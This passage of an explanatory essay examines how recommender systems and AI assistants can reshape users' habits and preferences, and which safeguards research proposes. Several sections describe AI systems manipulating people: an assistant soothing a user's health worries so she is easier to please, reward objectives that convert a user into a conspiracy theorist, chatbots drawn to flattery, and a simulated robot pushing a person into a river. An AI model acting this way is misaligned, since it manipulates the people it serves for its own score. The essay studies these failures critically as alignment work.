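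Another answer, which the entry also draws from Klenk's work, is that manipulation is a kind of carelessness. A manipulator wants to influence people and doesn't care whether the method gives them any good reason to do what they end up doing. This account suits recommenders well because it focuses on what the company did or failed to check. The Chinese platform whose bedtime reminders increased late-night viewing was trying to reduce it, so it would be odd to accuse the platform of manipulating its users that week. The accusation would be much more plausible against a company that learned of such an effect and kept the feature because it increased viewing.

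### Habits and later review

Steering that creates a habit also weakens the main safeguard against mistaken steering, which is the person's ability to reconsider. A customer who takes the fruit because it was at the front can decide differently the next day. Once taking the fruit is a habit, the customer is less likely to ask whether the change was a good one.

As a habit forms, accepting a recommendation becomes weaker evidence that the user wants it. In the first week, a viewer's choice to watch another episode is some evidence that she wants to. By the twentieth week, she may press the button because it is eleven o'clock and she is on the sofa. The log records an acceptance both times, so the company could mistake its success in forming a habit for growing approval of its recommendations.

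This objection can't apply to all habits, since people don't lose control of their lives by learning to brush their teeth without thinking. Susser and colleagues say that an autonomous person need not reflect on every action, as long as they could reflect on their reasons and accept them. A habit can also serve a decision the person has already made. Someone who decides to run three mornings a week, and does so until it becomes automatic, is less likely to skip a run because of a bad mood or cold weather.

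Aristotle gives the classic version of this thought in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People become brave by doing brave things and just by doing just things, much as they learn the lyre by playing it. On this view, a good character consists largely of good habits, and forming them is part of governing oneself. Precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices, works similarly. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Setting a daily limit on Instagram is a smaller example.

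Franklin and colleagues draw on an account of autonomy that rules out hidden ways of changing preferences, because they leave people unable to understand why they have the preferences they do. The account allows changes that people bring about in themselves, such as learning or deliberately shaping their character. By that standard, an app can help someone form a walking habit without threatening her autonomy, because she can explain where the habit came from and why she wanted it.

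The reply from self-control therefore works for the energy app and the music lessons, but not for the other two cases. The jazz listener never set out to change her taste. The late-night feed reverses precommitment. Ulysses decided with a clear head to bind himself against a weaker moment, while the feed gains most from such moments.

Aristotle thinks that lawmakers should make citizens good by forming their habits. This is steering by someone else, towards a goal the citizens may not have chosen. But he also holds that a person acts virtuously only if they know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake. A habit that someone has acquired without noticing, and can't explain, would fall short of his standard even if it were healthy.

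People can also keep a habit they chose after their reasons for choosing it no longer apply. The runner may develop a bad knee and still reach for her shoes at seven. The operators of a system that helps build a habit therefore have some responsibility to prompt people to review it, particularly since the system may hold the only remaining record of why they started.

### Why unavoidable influence is no excuse

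Designers sometimes defend steering by arguing that influence is unavoidable. Something has to come first in a list, and it will get more attention. Jesse and Jannach accept that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that since designers will influence people anyway, they might as well do so for people's benefit.

The premise is true, but it doesn't justify aiming at a chosen target. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man called Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on an underground train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones takes advantage of this to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the push.

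A recommender's incidental influence is easy to distinguish from deliberate steering, at least in theory. Suppose a company's engineers score songs by how far they move a listener towards jazz. The company can stop steering her by dropping that score, although whichever song comes first in the list will still influence her.

A system with a target is also harder to escape than the accidental effects of a list, because it keeps pushing the person in the same direction and adapts when they resist. Accidental effects may push the person in different directions on different days.

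Thaler and Sunstein are right that declining to choose a target doesn't make a designer innocent. A cafeteria manager who knows that customers take more of whatever comes first, and puts the cake there without thinking, is responsible for some of the cake they eat. The same is true of a company that ranks videos purely by predicted clicks and finds that people are sleeping less. Because designers can't avoid influencing people, they have a reason to find out what effects their rankings have. But to defend a particular target, they have to show that it is good and that they are pursuing it on fair terms.

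### The features that matter

Five features account for most of the moral difference between the four cases.

| | Energy app | Music teacher | Jazz promotion | Late-night feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | The user | The teacher, at the student's request | The service | The company, or nobody |
| Does the person know about it? | Yes | In outline | Only if the service says so | Usually not |
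| How can they refuse it? | Change the goal | Ask for other music | Skip each song | Stop watching each night |
| Can they undo the change? | Easily | No need to | Fairly easily | With effort, once it is a habit |
| Who benefits? | The user | The student and the teacher | The service, perhaps the listener | Mainly the company |

Who sets the target matters most, because it affects how we should judge the other features. People pursuing their own goal know what it is, have a reason to want the change, and can see when the system has gone wrong. The other features have to make up for the loss of these protections when someone else sets the target.

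Disclosure helps only if people learn something they can use. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people that someone is manipulating them isn't enough, and that they also need to know who is doing it, how and why. One sentence above the playlist would explain most of this for the jazz promotion. Some designers may worry that disclosure would spoil the effect, and Yeung quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". But if a path stops working once people know where it leads, they probably accepted the steps only because they didn't know.

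Steering is easy to refuse only if people can decline the target as well as each step towards it. The listener who can only skip jazz songs one at a time has to keep refusing, whereas a button that ends the promotion would let her refuse once. Without such a button, a system that responds to every refusal by trying another route is uncomfortably close to nagging.

Reversibility matters more for habits than for single choices. A company can take a minute to stop recommending late-night videos, but a viewer who associates her bed with her phone may need weeks to change that. The recommender's record of her past behavior can also make it harder for her to change, which is the problem behind Rystrøm's "Barrier-to-Exit". If a change of taste takes a long time to show in her data, she will keep receiving recommendations that suit her old tastes.

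It isn't wrong for a company to benefit from a habit it helps to create. Music teachers charge for lessons, and an energy app may charge a subscription. The danger is a conflict of interest, as when a company earns more the more sleep its viewers lose. The company is then a poor judge of whether the habit is good for them, and the fact that they accepted its recommendations is only weak evidence that it is.

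## Which preferences should judge a change in preferences?

A viewer whose feed has gradually led her to stay up late may sincerely say she is glad. If asked a year earlier, she might have said she never wanted to live like that. It isn't obvious which answer should count. She would have given the earlier one before she knew what the late nights were like, and she may give the later one only because of how the feed has changed her.

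Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food. If the assistant obeys, her first request achieved nothing, but if it refuses, software is overruling an adult's decision about what she eats.

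A second version of the story is harder to judge. Developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it soothes her worries about her health because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

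What someone asks for can change even when what they want hasn't. If Alice orders a burger after a bad day, she may not have changed her mind about anything. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which looks at people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that an AI system should follow some shifts and perhaps ignore others, such as those of people who haven't yet formed a settled view. The difficult cases are those in which someone really has changed their mind.

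### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which a single fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change along with the person, in a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The situations the world can be in |
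| Θ (theta) | The states of mind the person can be in |
| A | The actions open to the system |
| T(s′, θ′ \| s, θ, a) | The chance that action a turns situation s and state of mind θ into s′ and θ′ |
| R_θ(s, a, s′) | The score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a and its result |

A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person scores a result, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Because θ′ appears in T, the system's actions can change the state of mind used for scoring. Every score is relative to a particular θ, so we can ask how the earlier Alice would score a meal that the later Alice ordered.

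The model doesn't determine whose scores to use, so designers have to add an objective, a rule for scoring a whole history of actions and states of mind. If every version of the person would rate the same policy best, that policy is the natural choice, although some objectives can still favour another. If no such policy exists, the paper calls the situation normatively ambiguous.

The paper also says that a policy influences someone if their state of mind develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define for a feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

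### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. If it shows him the content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he becomes his old self again. Bob scores the system's actions very differently as a conspiracy theorist than he does as his old self.

| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
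|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the designers add up each moment's score as Bob himself would give it at that moment. The original Bob scores the first piece of content at −100. By the next moment he is a conspiracy theorist, so every later piece scores +100. Over a horizon of H moments,

total from always showing the content = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

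total from doing nothing = 10 × H.

| Horizon | Always showing the content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Converting Bob gives the higher total at any horizon above two. The arithmetic is like that of the crime-series example, in which a recommender gave up some engagement early to gain more later. But these scores are Bob's own verdicts, not clicks, so a company can't avoid the problem by measuring satisfaction instead of engagement. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind, where the change can't be reversed. If the changed person's average score is higher than the best average the unchanged person could have, making the change always gives the higher total over a long enough horizon.

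Bob is content for nine moments out of ten, but the sum doesn't settle whether he was harmed. It assumes that a −100 from one Bob and a +100 from the other measure the same thing, which is doubtful. The sum also encourages what the paper calls strategic voting. If the original Bob knew that his later self would outvote him, he could score the first piece of content at −1,000. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

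Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects the original Bob, but it can also keep him from changing. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants. Because only his initial preferences count, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content indefinitely and to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask to stay one.

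Judging by initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone in a way they end up disliking. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He never gets round to it, so his assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet he dislikes the life, but it still scores highly by his initial preferences, so the assistant keeps encouraging him to write.

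### Eight objectives, and what goes wrong with each

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on small examples like these.

| Objective | Whose verdict counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It converts Bob even at a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It locks in a bad start and makes Derek miserable |
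| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | It rules out improving on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only if the system leaves their development unchanged | It often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later moments | It serves clickbait that costs the person's trust later |
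| Privileged reward | One state of mind that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person out of it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | One objection is enough to block an action |

Some existing systems come close to one of these objectives, though nobody chose it on ethical grounds. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time approximates real-time reward, since each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment. Feeds that only predict the next click are roughly myopic. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles final reward, which gives the chatbot an incentive to win people over with flattery.

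ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) is the most cautious of these rules. A policy qualifies only if every possible version of the person scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the qualifying policies, the designers pick one that they can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always qualifies, so the rule would often select it. That is slightly unfair, because inaction loses to any other qualifying policy that some version of the person prefers. Still, nothing else qualifies in Bob's case, and each additional version of a person could rule out more policies.

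Unanimity doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, so he drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy. Every version of Charlie scores better under it, although he might reasonably object to a system that frightened him into drinking more.

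The paper concludes that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Its examples are tiny and use scores the researchers chose, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people.

### The same numbers with a different story

Another of the paper's examples suggests that a better formula may not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while she is tired. Once she starts, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudge. She even wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired, although she won't want it to then.

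Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy content and energetic Diana in place of converted Bob. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but no objective that uses only these scores can recommend both. The difference between the cases must lie outside the scores, perhaps in how the change happens or in whether the new state of mind rests on false beliefs.

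Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description of each case might include the difference. But they doubt that designers could write down everything relevant for a system that handles hobbies, politics and diets at once. Philosophers have tried to say which facts are relevant.

### Where the new preference came from

One reason to discount the later Alice's approval is how she came to it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which Carroll and colleagues describe as changes that people undergo without intending to. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes his mind because he can't reach the grapes, without learning anything about how they taste. Similarly, a viewer whose feed stops offering documentaries may conclude that she never much liked them.

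But many good preferences start in the same way. A runner who ruins his knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what he can still do, and it would be odd to call his love of swimming false. Most people's taste in food depends a lot on what their parents happened to cook. An unintended origin is a reason to reexamine a preference, but not enough to reject it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considers a man who longed to be a poet when he was young and no longer cares. Many people would say his old ambition gives him no reason to write poems now, even though the young man wanted to be a poet whatever he might want later. If such a desire no longer counts once the person stops having it, Alice's first request seems not to count either.

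Parfit describes the present-aim theory, on which it is rational for people to act on the aims they have now. The theory fits the poet well, because his ambition faded on its own, but it doesn't fit Alice. She made her request because she expected to want something else later, and on this theory no such request could bind her. Worse, anyone who can change her present aims also controls what it is rational for her to do.

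### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the earlier self is sometimes in no position to judge. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it, and this new knowledge profoundly changes what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example, and the example philosophers discuss most is becoming a parent. People don't know what the new life would be like for them until they are living it, and by then they judge it by values that the experience gave them.

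People can ask others who have been through the same change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a man who would rather not have children but has talked to enough parents to expect that he would feel differently if he adopted. A platform with records of millions of users might predict such reversals even better. These predictions partly answer Paul's point about ignorance, but we still don't know which self to trust, since someone could also have predicted that Bob would be pleased with his new beliefs.

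In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard pays more attention to the time between the two selves. Her account is closer to a reply to the view that such choices can't have a rational basis, although Carroll and colleagues group her with Paul as holding it. She argues that people usually work gradually towards values they only partly understand, as someone might take a music class hoping to learn to love music they can't yet appreciate. The student who came for film scores and left with Bach fits this well, since she was trying to become someone who could judge Bach.

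Aspiration explains how people can reasonably change their own values, but it is less helpful when someone else is changing them. Aspirants have to trust a guide because they can't yet tell good guidance from bad. Bob may believe he is learning to think for himself, and each new video will seem to him to confirm it.

### Asking people themselves

Thaler and Sunstein proposed a simpler standard, that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. According to Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), this standard works when people already know what they want and a nudge helps them find it. It can also work when a nudge helps them overcome a self-control problem. It gives no single answer when people would be content with either of two outcomes, or when the nudge itself creates the preference that leads them to approve of it later. For example, a listener might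 end up equally glad whether a service steered her to jazz or to folk music.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard can't settle transformative choices, and suggest that a broader measure of welfare might. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects more fundamentally to the standard's appeal to "purified" preferences, roughly those that people would have if they reasoned without error. He argues that behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options to purify.

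Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows how much purifying preferences can matter with the example of a government that nudges someone to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. Whether the person would approve after careful thought depends on how much less they care about their distant future than about the present, and on whether caring much less is an error. Experts disagree about whether it is, so anyone applying the test has to take a side.

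### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew shows that it isn't enough to ask people both before and after a change in their preferences and approve it only if they favour it both times. For example, someone thinking about adopting a child values each possible life as follows.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

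They prefer parenthood at both times, so adopting passes the test. But adopting also makes them value their whole life far less, whereas staying childless would have left them only slightly disappointed.

Pettigrew's remedy is to treat a person as something like a committee of selves. The value of a possible life is the weighted average of how each self in that life values it. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter,

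value of adopting = ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

value of not adopting = 120,

because someone who doesn't adopt goes on valuing the childless life at 120. The present self should therefore decline, and a nudge towards adopting would be wrong.

The method does less well with the man who would rather not have children. He values parenthood at 8 and a childless life at 12, but if he adopted he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge the man to adopt. But Pettigrew introduced this case as one in which the nudge seems illegitimate, because the government would be pushing the man towards a life he doesn't want, knowing that he will change his mind.

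The future self is so enthusiastic that its preferences decide the matter with only a little over a thirtieth of the weight. This is worrying for recommenders, because a system could earn approval by making people intensely devoted to whatever it promotes. Pettigrew's weights at first favour leaving Bob alone, which scores +10, over converting him, which scores ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50. But if the converted Bob scored the content at +400, converting him would score +25, and the present Bob ought to welcome it.

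Pettigrew's partial defence is that people may give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. That might protect Bob, but it would hardly protect a viewer who has merely come to love watching until 2 am. Pettigrew also recognises that others may struggle to discover the weights a person gives to different selves, and that many people have never settled on any.

### Preferences about preferences

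Another possibility is to judge the change by the preferences the person wants to have. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that only these meta-preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. Someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them would be grateful to a recommender that changed their taste, so a system that avoided all influence on tastes would fail them.

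Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable. In Ashton and Franklin's example, passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat but not their wish to be healthy. Judging by meta-preferences therefore works fairly well in the first version of Alice's story. If she still wants to be a healthy eater when she orders the burger, her meta-preference hasn't changed, and it gives the assistant a reason to hesitate.

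However, meta-preferences can conflict with one another and with ordinary preferences. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong preference. If a man loves thrillers and vaguely feels that he ought to like documentaries, a recommender doesn't need to change his taste. Sometimes we should doubt the meta-preference, as when someone's upbringing has left them ashamed of a harmless pleasure. Franklin and colleagues also point out that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, not in calm reflection.

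Meta-preferences are also hard to discover. A guilty pleasure and an innocent one can produce the same clicks. Asking people directly helps, but the wording affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are the same. They conclude that asking about a preference partly creates it. (How a company might ask in practice is a design question.)

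Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their full approval. This is roughly what happens in the second version of Alice's story, where the assistant targets her concern for her health rather than her appetite. Judging her meta-preferences would require even higher-order preferences, which a system might also influence.

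The economist David George replies, in Carroll and colleagues' summary, that most changes affect ordinary preferences, and that even when meta-preferences also change, we can still use them as a standard so long as the two don't move in step. This seems right for changes that happen by themselves. But a system that maximises satisfaction has an incentive to move them in step, because people usually find a pleasure more satisfying when they don't feel guilty about it.

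Kanwal and Tran try to avoid relying on any single judge. They propose that a system should improve people's well-being within five constraints, which they also call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: people should approve of the whole course of events when they look back.
- Bounded influence: it should change people only so much and so fast.
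- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment: when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Alice is a good test of this list. The soothing assistant satisfies the first two constraints, since she no longer feels torn and approves of everything in retrospect. If it soothed her with false claims about her diet, epistemic integrity would rule it out. If it only reassured her and changed the subject, most of the work would fall to bounded influence, which requires

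d(t) ≤ δ at every step, and d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T) ≤ B,

where d(t) is the distance between her expected preferences at step t and those she would have had under some baseline policy. The first limit caps how far her preferences can be from the baseline at any time, so a guidance path can't get round it by moving her in small steps. The second limit counts the distance again at every step, so even a change that has stopped growing keeps using up the budget. A walking app whose users kept their new preference for years would therefore eventually break the rule, unless the designers chose a baseline that already included such coaching.

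Kanwal and Tran leave δ, B and the baseline unspecified. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have been without the system is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where people were already on a harmful course. They call the five constraints meta-preferences, but the constraints are their own proposals for everyone, and a particular user may not share them.

### Are habits easier than values?

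Many habits avoid the worst of this problem because a habit can change while the person's goals stay the same, so their earlier and later selves may not disagree about whether the change was good. John wanted lower bills before his energy app shortened his water heating, and he still wants them. The habitual popcorn eaters finished the stale popcorn but still disliked it, so we can judge the habit by their own taste.

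Paul's problem is also milder here, because a woman can try walking after lunch for two months and stop if she doesn't care for it, whereas nobody can try parenthood for two months and then decide. If the habit has formed, stopping will take some effort, but she will know what she is giving up.

A habit that looks unwanted may not be a self-control problem, though. Calling it one assumes that the person's plan was right and that departing from it was a mistake. That may be true of Diana, but the nurse who watches videos after a late shift may have no better plan that she is failing to follow.

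Habits can also change the standards people use to judge those habits. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Many choices in a feed are like that, since few people have firm views on which of two unfamiliar clips to watch. Small changes can also add up over several years. Someone who starts running to lose weight may end up with running friends, running holidays and a different idea of who they are, and may no longer care about their weight.

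The easier cases are therefore those in which the person's goal stays the same when their behaviour changes, whether or not we call the behaviour a habit. If Alice orders fast food every Friday and still wants to be healthy, the remaining question is how firmly the assistant should hold her to her plan. If she no longer wants to be healthy, the reason matters. The earlier Alice would have accepted the change if her doctor had told her that the danger had passed, but not if an assistant had encouraged it because she was easier to please once she stopped worrying.

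## How can a system be built to change habits only in ways people accept?

Designers can guard against changes that people would clearly reject without first settling which preferences to judge a change by. They can estimate before launch how a recommender will change people, train it so that changing them earns it no extra reward, or give users more control. Researchers have tested the more ambitious algorithms on simulated people, while the evidence for simple controls, such as daily time limits, comes from real people.

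### Predicting the change before launch

A company usually finds out how a recommender changes people by using it on them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating the effect beforehand, from logs of what each person saw and chose. A neural network reads a person's history and estimates their current preferences as a list of numbers. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers train the network to predict the next choice, using an assumed link between the two:

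chance of choosing an item ∝ its share of the list × e^(β × match).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", the match is how well the item fits the person's preferences, and β is how consistently the person picks what fits. If a list contains two films with matches of 1 and 0, someone with a β of 1 picks the better match 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 4 picks it 98% of the time.

The software can then use the network to forecast how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it. It generates the list that the recommender would show a person, draws a likely choice, adds both to the person's history and estimates their preferences again, then repeats this for many people. The log needs to contain varied recommendations, because a company that has only shown people cliffhangers has little evidence of how they would respond to anything else.

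### A penalty for moving people

A forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore list a few "safe shifts", meaning ways for preferences to develop that seem unlikely to do harm, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One is for the person's initial preferences to stay as they are. Another is the change that random recommendations would produce, which stands in for life without a recommender. During training, each item that a person chooses earns

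value under their present preferences + value under their initial preferences + value under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

If a documentary fan now watches only crime series, each new episode scores well on the first term and badly on the others, so the system gains less from having changed her habits.

The table shows the results for simulated people when the researchers gave the three terms equal weight. The first column is the engagement that a company would normally maximise.

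| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Lengthening the horizon raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but the items people ended up choosing were worth nothing to them when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty raised that value to 6.21. With the penalty, engagement was 30% lower than in the unpenalised long-horizon system, but only 8% lower than in the short-sighted one.

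The researchers trained these systems on the simulation's true rules, which no company would know for real people. When they trained the penalised system on the network's forecasts instead, it did almost as well, scoring 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 under initial preferences. The forecasts were less reliable for judging a harmful system. Under initial preferences, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender had a forecast score of 1.28, but its true score was −0.08. The forecasts still ranked the systems correctly, so a company could use them to choose between two designs, but using a fixed minimum score might let a harmful one through.

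The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The simulated people chose most consistently when their tastes were far from where they started, so a system could satisfy them more reliably by moving them there. They also adopted the preferences that would be easiest to satisfy with the recommendations they expected. The experiment shows that the penalty can restrain a system that has learned to exploit such people, but it doesn't estimate how often commercial recommenders exploit people this way.

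Later work has exposed problems with the choice of safe shifts. Each of the three terms closely matches one of the eight objectives that Micah Carroll and other colleagues later found inadequate. Combining the terms helps Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten moments, showing him conspiracy content scores 800 by his preferences at each moment, but −1,000 by his initial preferences and −1,000 by those he would have had if the system had left him alone. The total is −1,200, compared with 300 for doing nothing. But Diana, whom an AI trainer could nudge to exercise, has the same scores, so the penalty would also stop the trainer from nudging her.

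Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline either, because they can also shape people's tastes. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, a person who gets mostly random recommendations eventually develops the same tastes, whatever they liked at first.

Kanwal and Tran, whose limit on influence closely resembles this penalty, suggest a more practical way to measure the change. Developers can compare how people act in a fixed situation, without estimating their hidden preferences. For example, a streaming service might offer everyone the same twenty programmes once a month and see whether users of a new recommender choose differently from other users. This test could miss changes that don't affect choices among those programmes.

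### Taking away the reason to change people

Another approach is to train a system so that changing people doesn't improve its score. The simplest way is to shorten the horizon. But the short-horizon recommender in the table still moved people away from their initial preferences, though less than the long-horizon one did.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep the long horizon but change what counts towards the score. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The designers forecast how the delicate part would develop under some default, then score each action as if that forecast had come true. The score therefore excludes any reward the system could gain by changing the delicate part.

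For the viewer whom a recommender could turn into a crime fan, pushing crime series brought 60 units of engagement over ten sessions, and a varied mix brought 50. If the designers treat her tastes as delicate, they score each session as if those tastes had not changed. Each session of crime series then scores 3, so pushing them scores 30 in total, and the system does better with the varied mix.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. The long path is worth 1 point and the short one 10, and an ordinary program learns to push the person into a river and take the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the program has no incentive to change it and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the program takes the short path, because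 it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. A recommender built this way could likewise start suggesting opera to a viewer who discovers it through a friend, whereas a penalty based on her initial preferences would discourage it from showing her any.

Designers can choose the default by simulating how the person would develop under a recommender they trust, assuming some ordinary rate of drift, or freezing the person's present state. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three methods in the simulated news service from the research on hidden incentives. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Simulating a trusted recommender worked slightly better than the other two.

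### What remains when the incentive is gone

Some drift remained in the news simulation, and even random recommendations caused some, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their interests faster, whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

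Habits are unlikely to be stable in this sense, because repetition builds them whatever its purpose. A feed that offers a video at eleven every night, only because the viewer will enjoy it, can still get her into the habit of reaching for her phone at that time. Path-specific training would stop the feed from showing her a less enjoyable video tonight in order to build that habit, but it wouldn't stop the habit from forming.

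The designers also have to decide what to protect. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty, assuming that earning loyalty through good service is fine. Loyalty increased as fast as before. Allowing this may be reasonable for a newspaper, but some people would like to weaken their habit of returning.

Ordinary experiments can't measure the score beyond a single step, because it combines the effects of an action with the state of mind the person would have had if the system had acted differently. Designers therefore need a simulation or strong assumptions, as well as knowledge of which parts of a person's life affect which others. The method works best when they can observe the delicate part directly, such as a setting the user has chosen.

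### When longer sessions mean less value

A company that wants only to make people happy can still build habits they dislike if it takes what they do as evidence of what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

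Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the reflective self still wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self carries on with probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". Let v be the average value of an item that the reflective self wants, and W the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. On average,

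items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items the person wants and the second covers those that follow. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so a viewer wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
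| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 14 videos and leave her worse off by 4, so she stops visiting. A company that tracked session length would see steady improvement until she left.

If the company instead keeps p at 0 and improves the videos until she wants nine, she again watches nine, but her net benefit is 9 rather than 1. Both changes would look the same in an A/B test that measured only session length.

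Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to distinguish the cases. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. A company collects far fewer survey answers than clicks, so the researchers would use surveys mainly to find out whether more engagement with a kind of content tends to be good or bad. The company could then rely on engagement where it agrees with the survey answers. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 synthesis, reports that many recommenders already combine engagement with other signals, so this wouldn't require a completely new kind of system.

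The model also shows why the same feature can help on one service and annoy people on another. Suppose every tenth item is a reminder to take a break, which has no value or moreishness and leaves the person's interest in further videos unchanged. When p is 0.8, the average session falls from 9 items to about 8.1, and the net benefit rises from 1 to about 1.9. When p is 0, the reminders only interrupt the session, and the net benefit falls from 5 to about 4.4.

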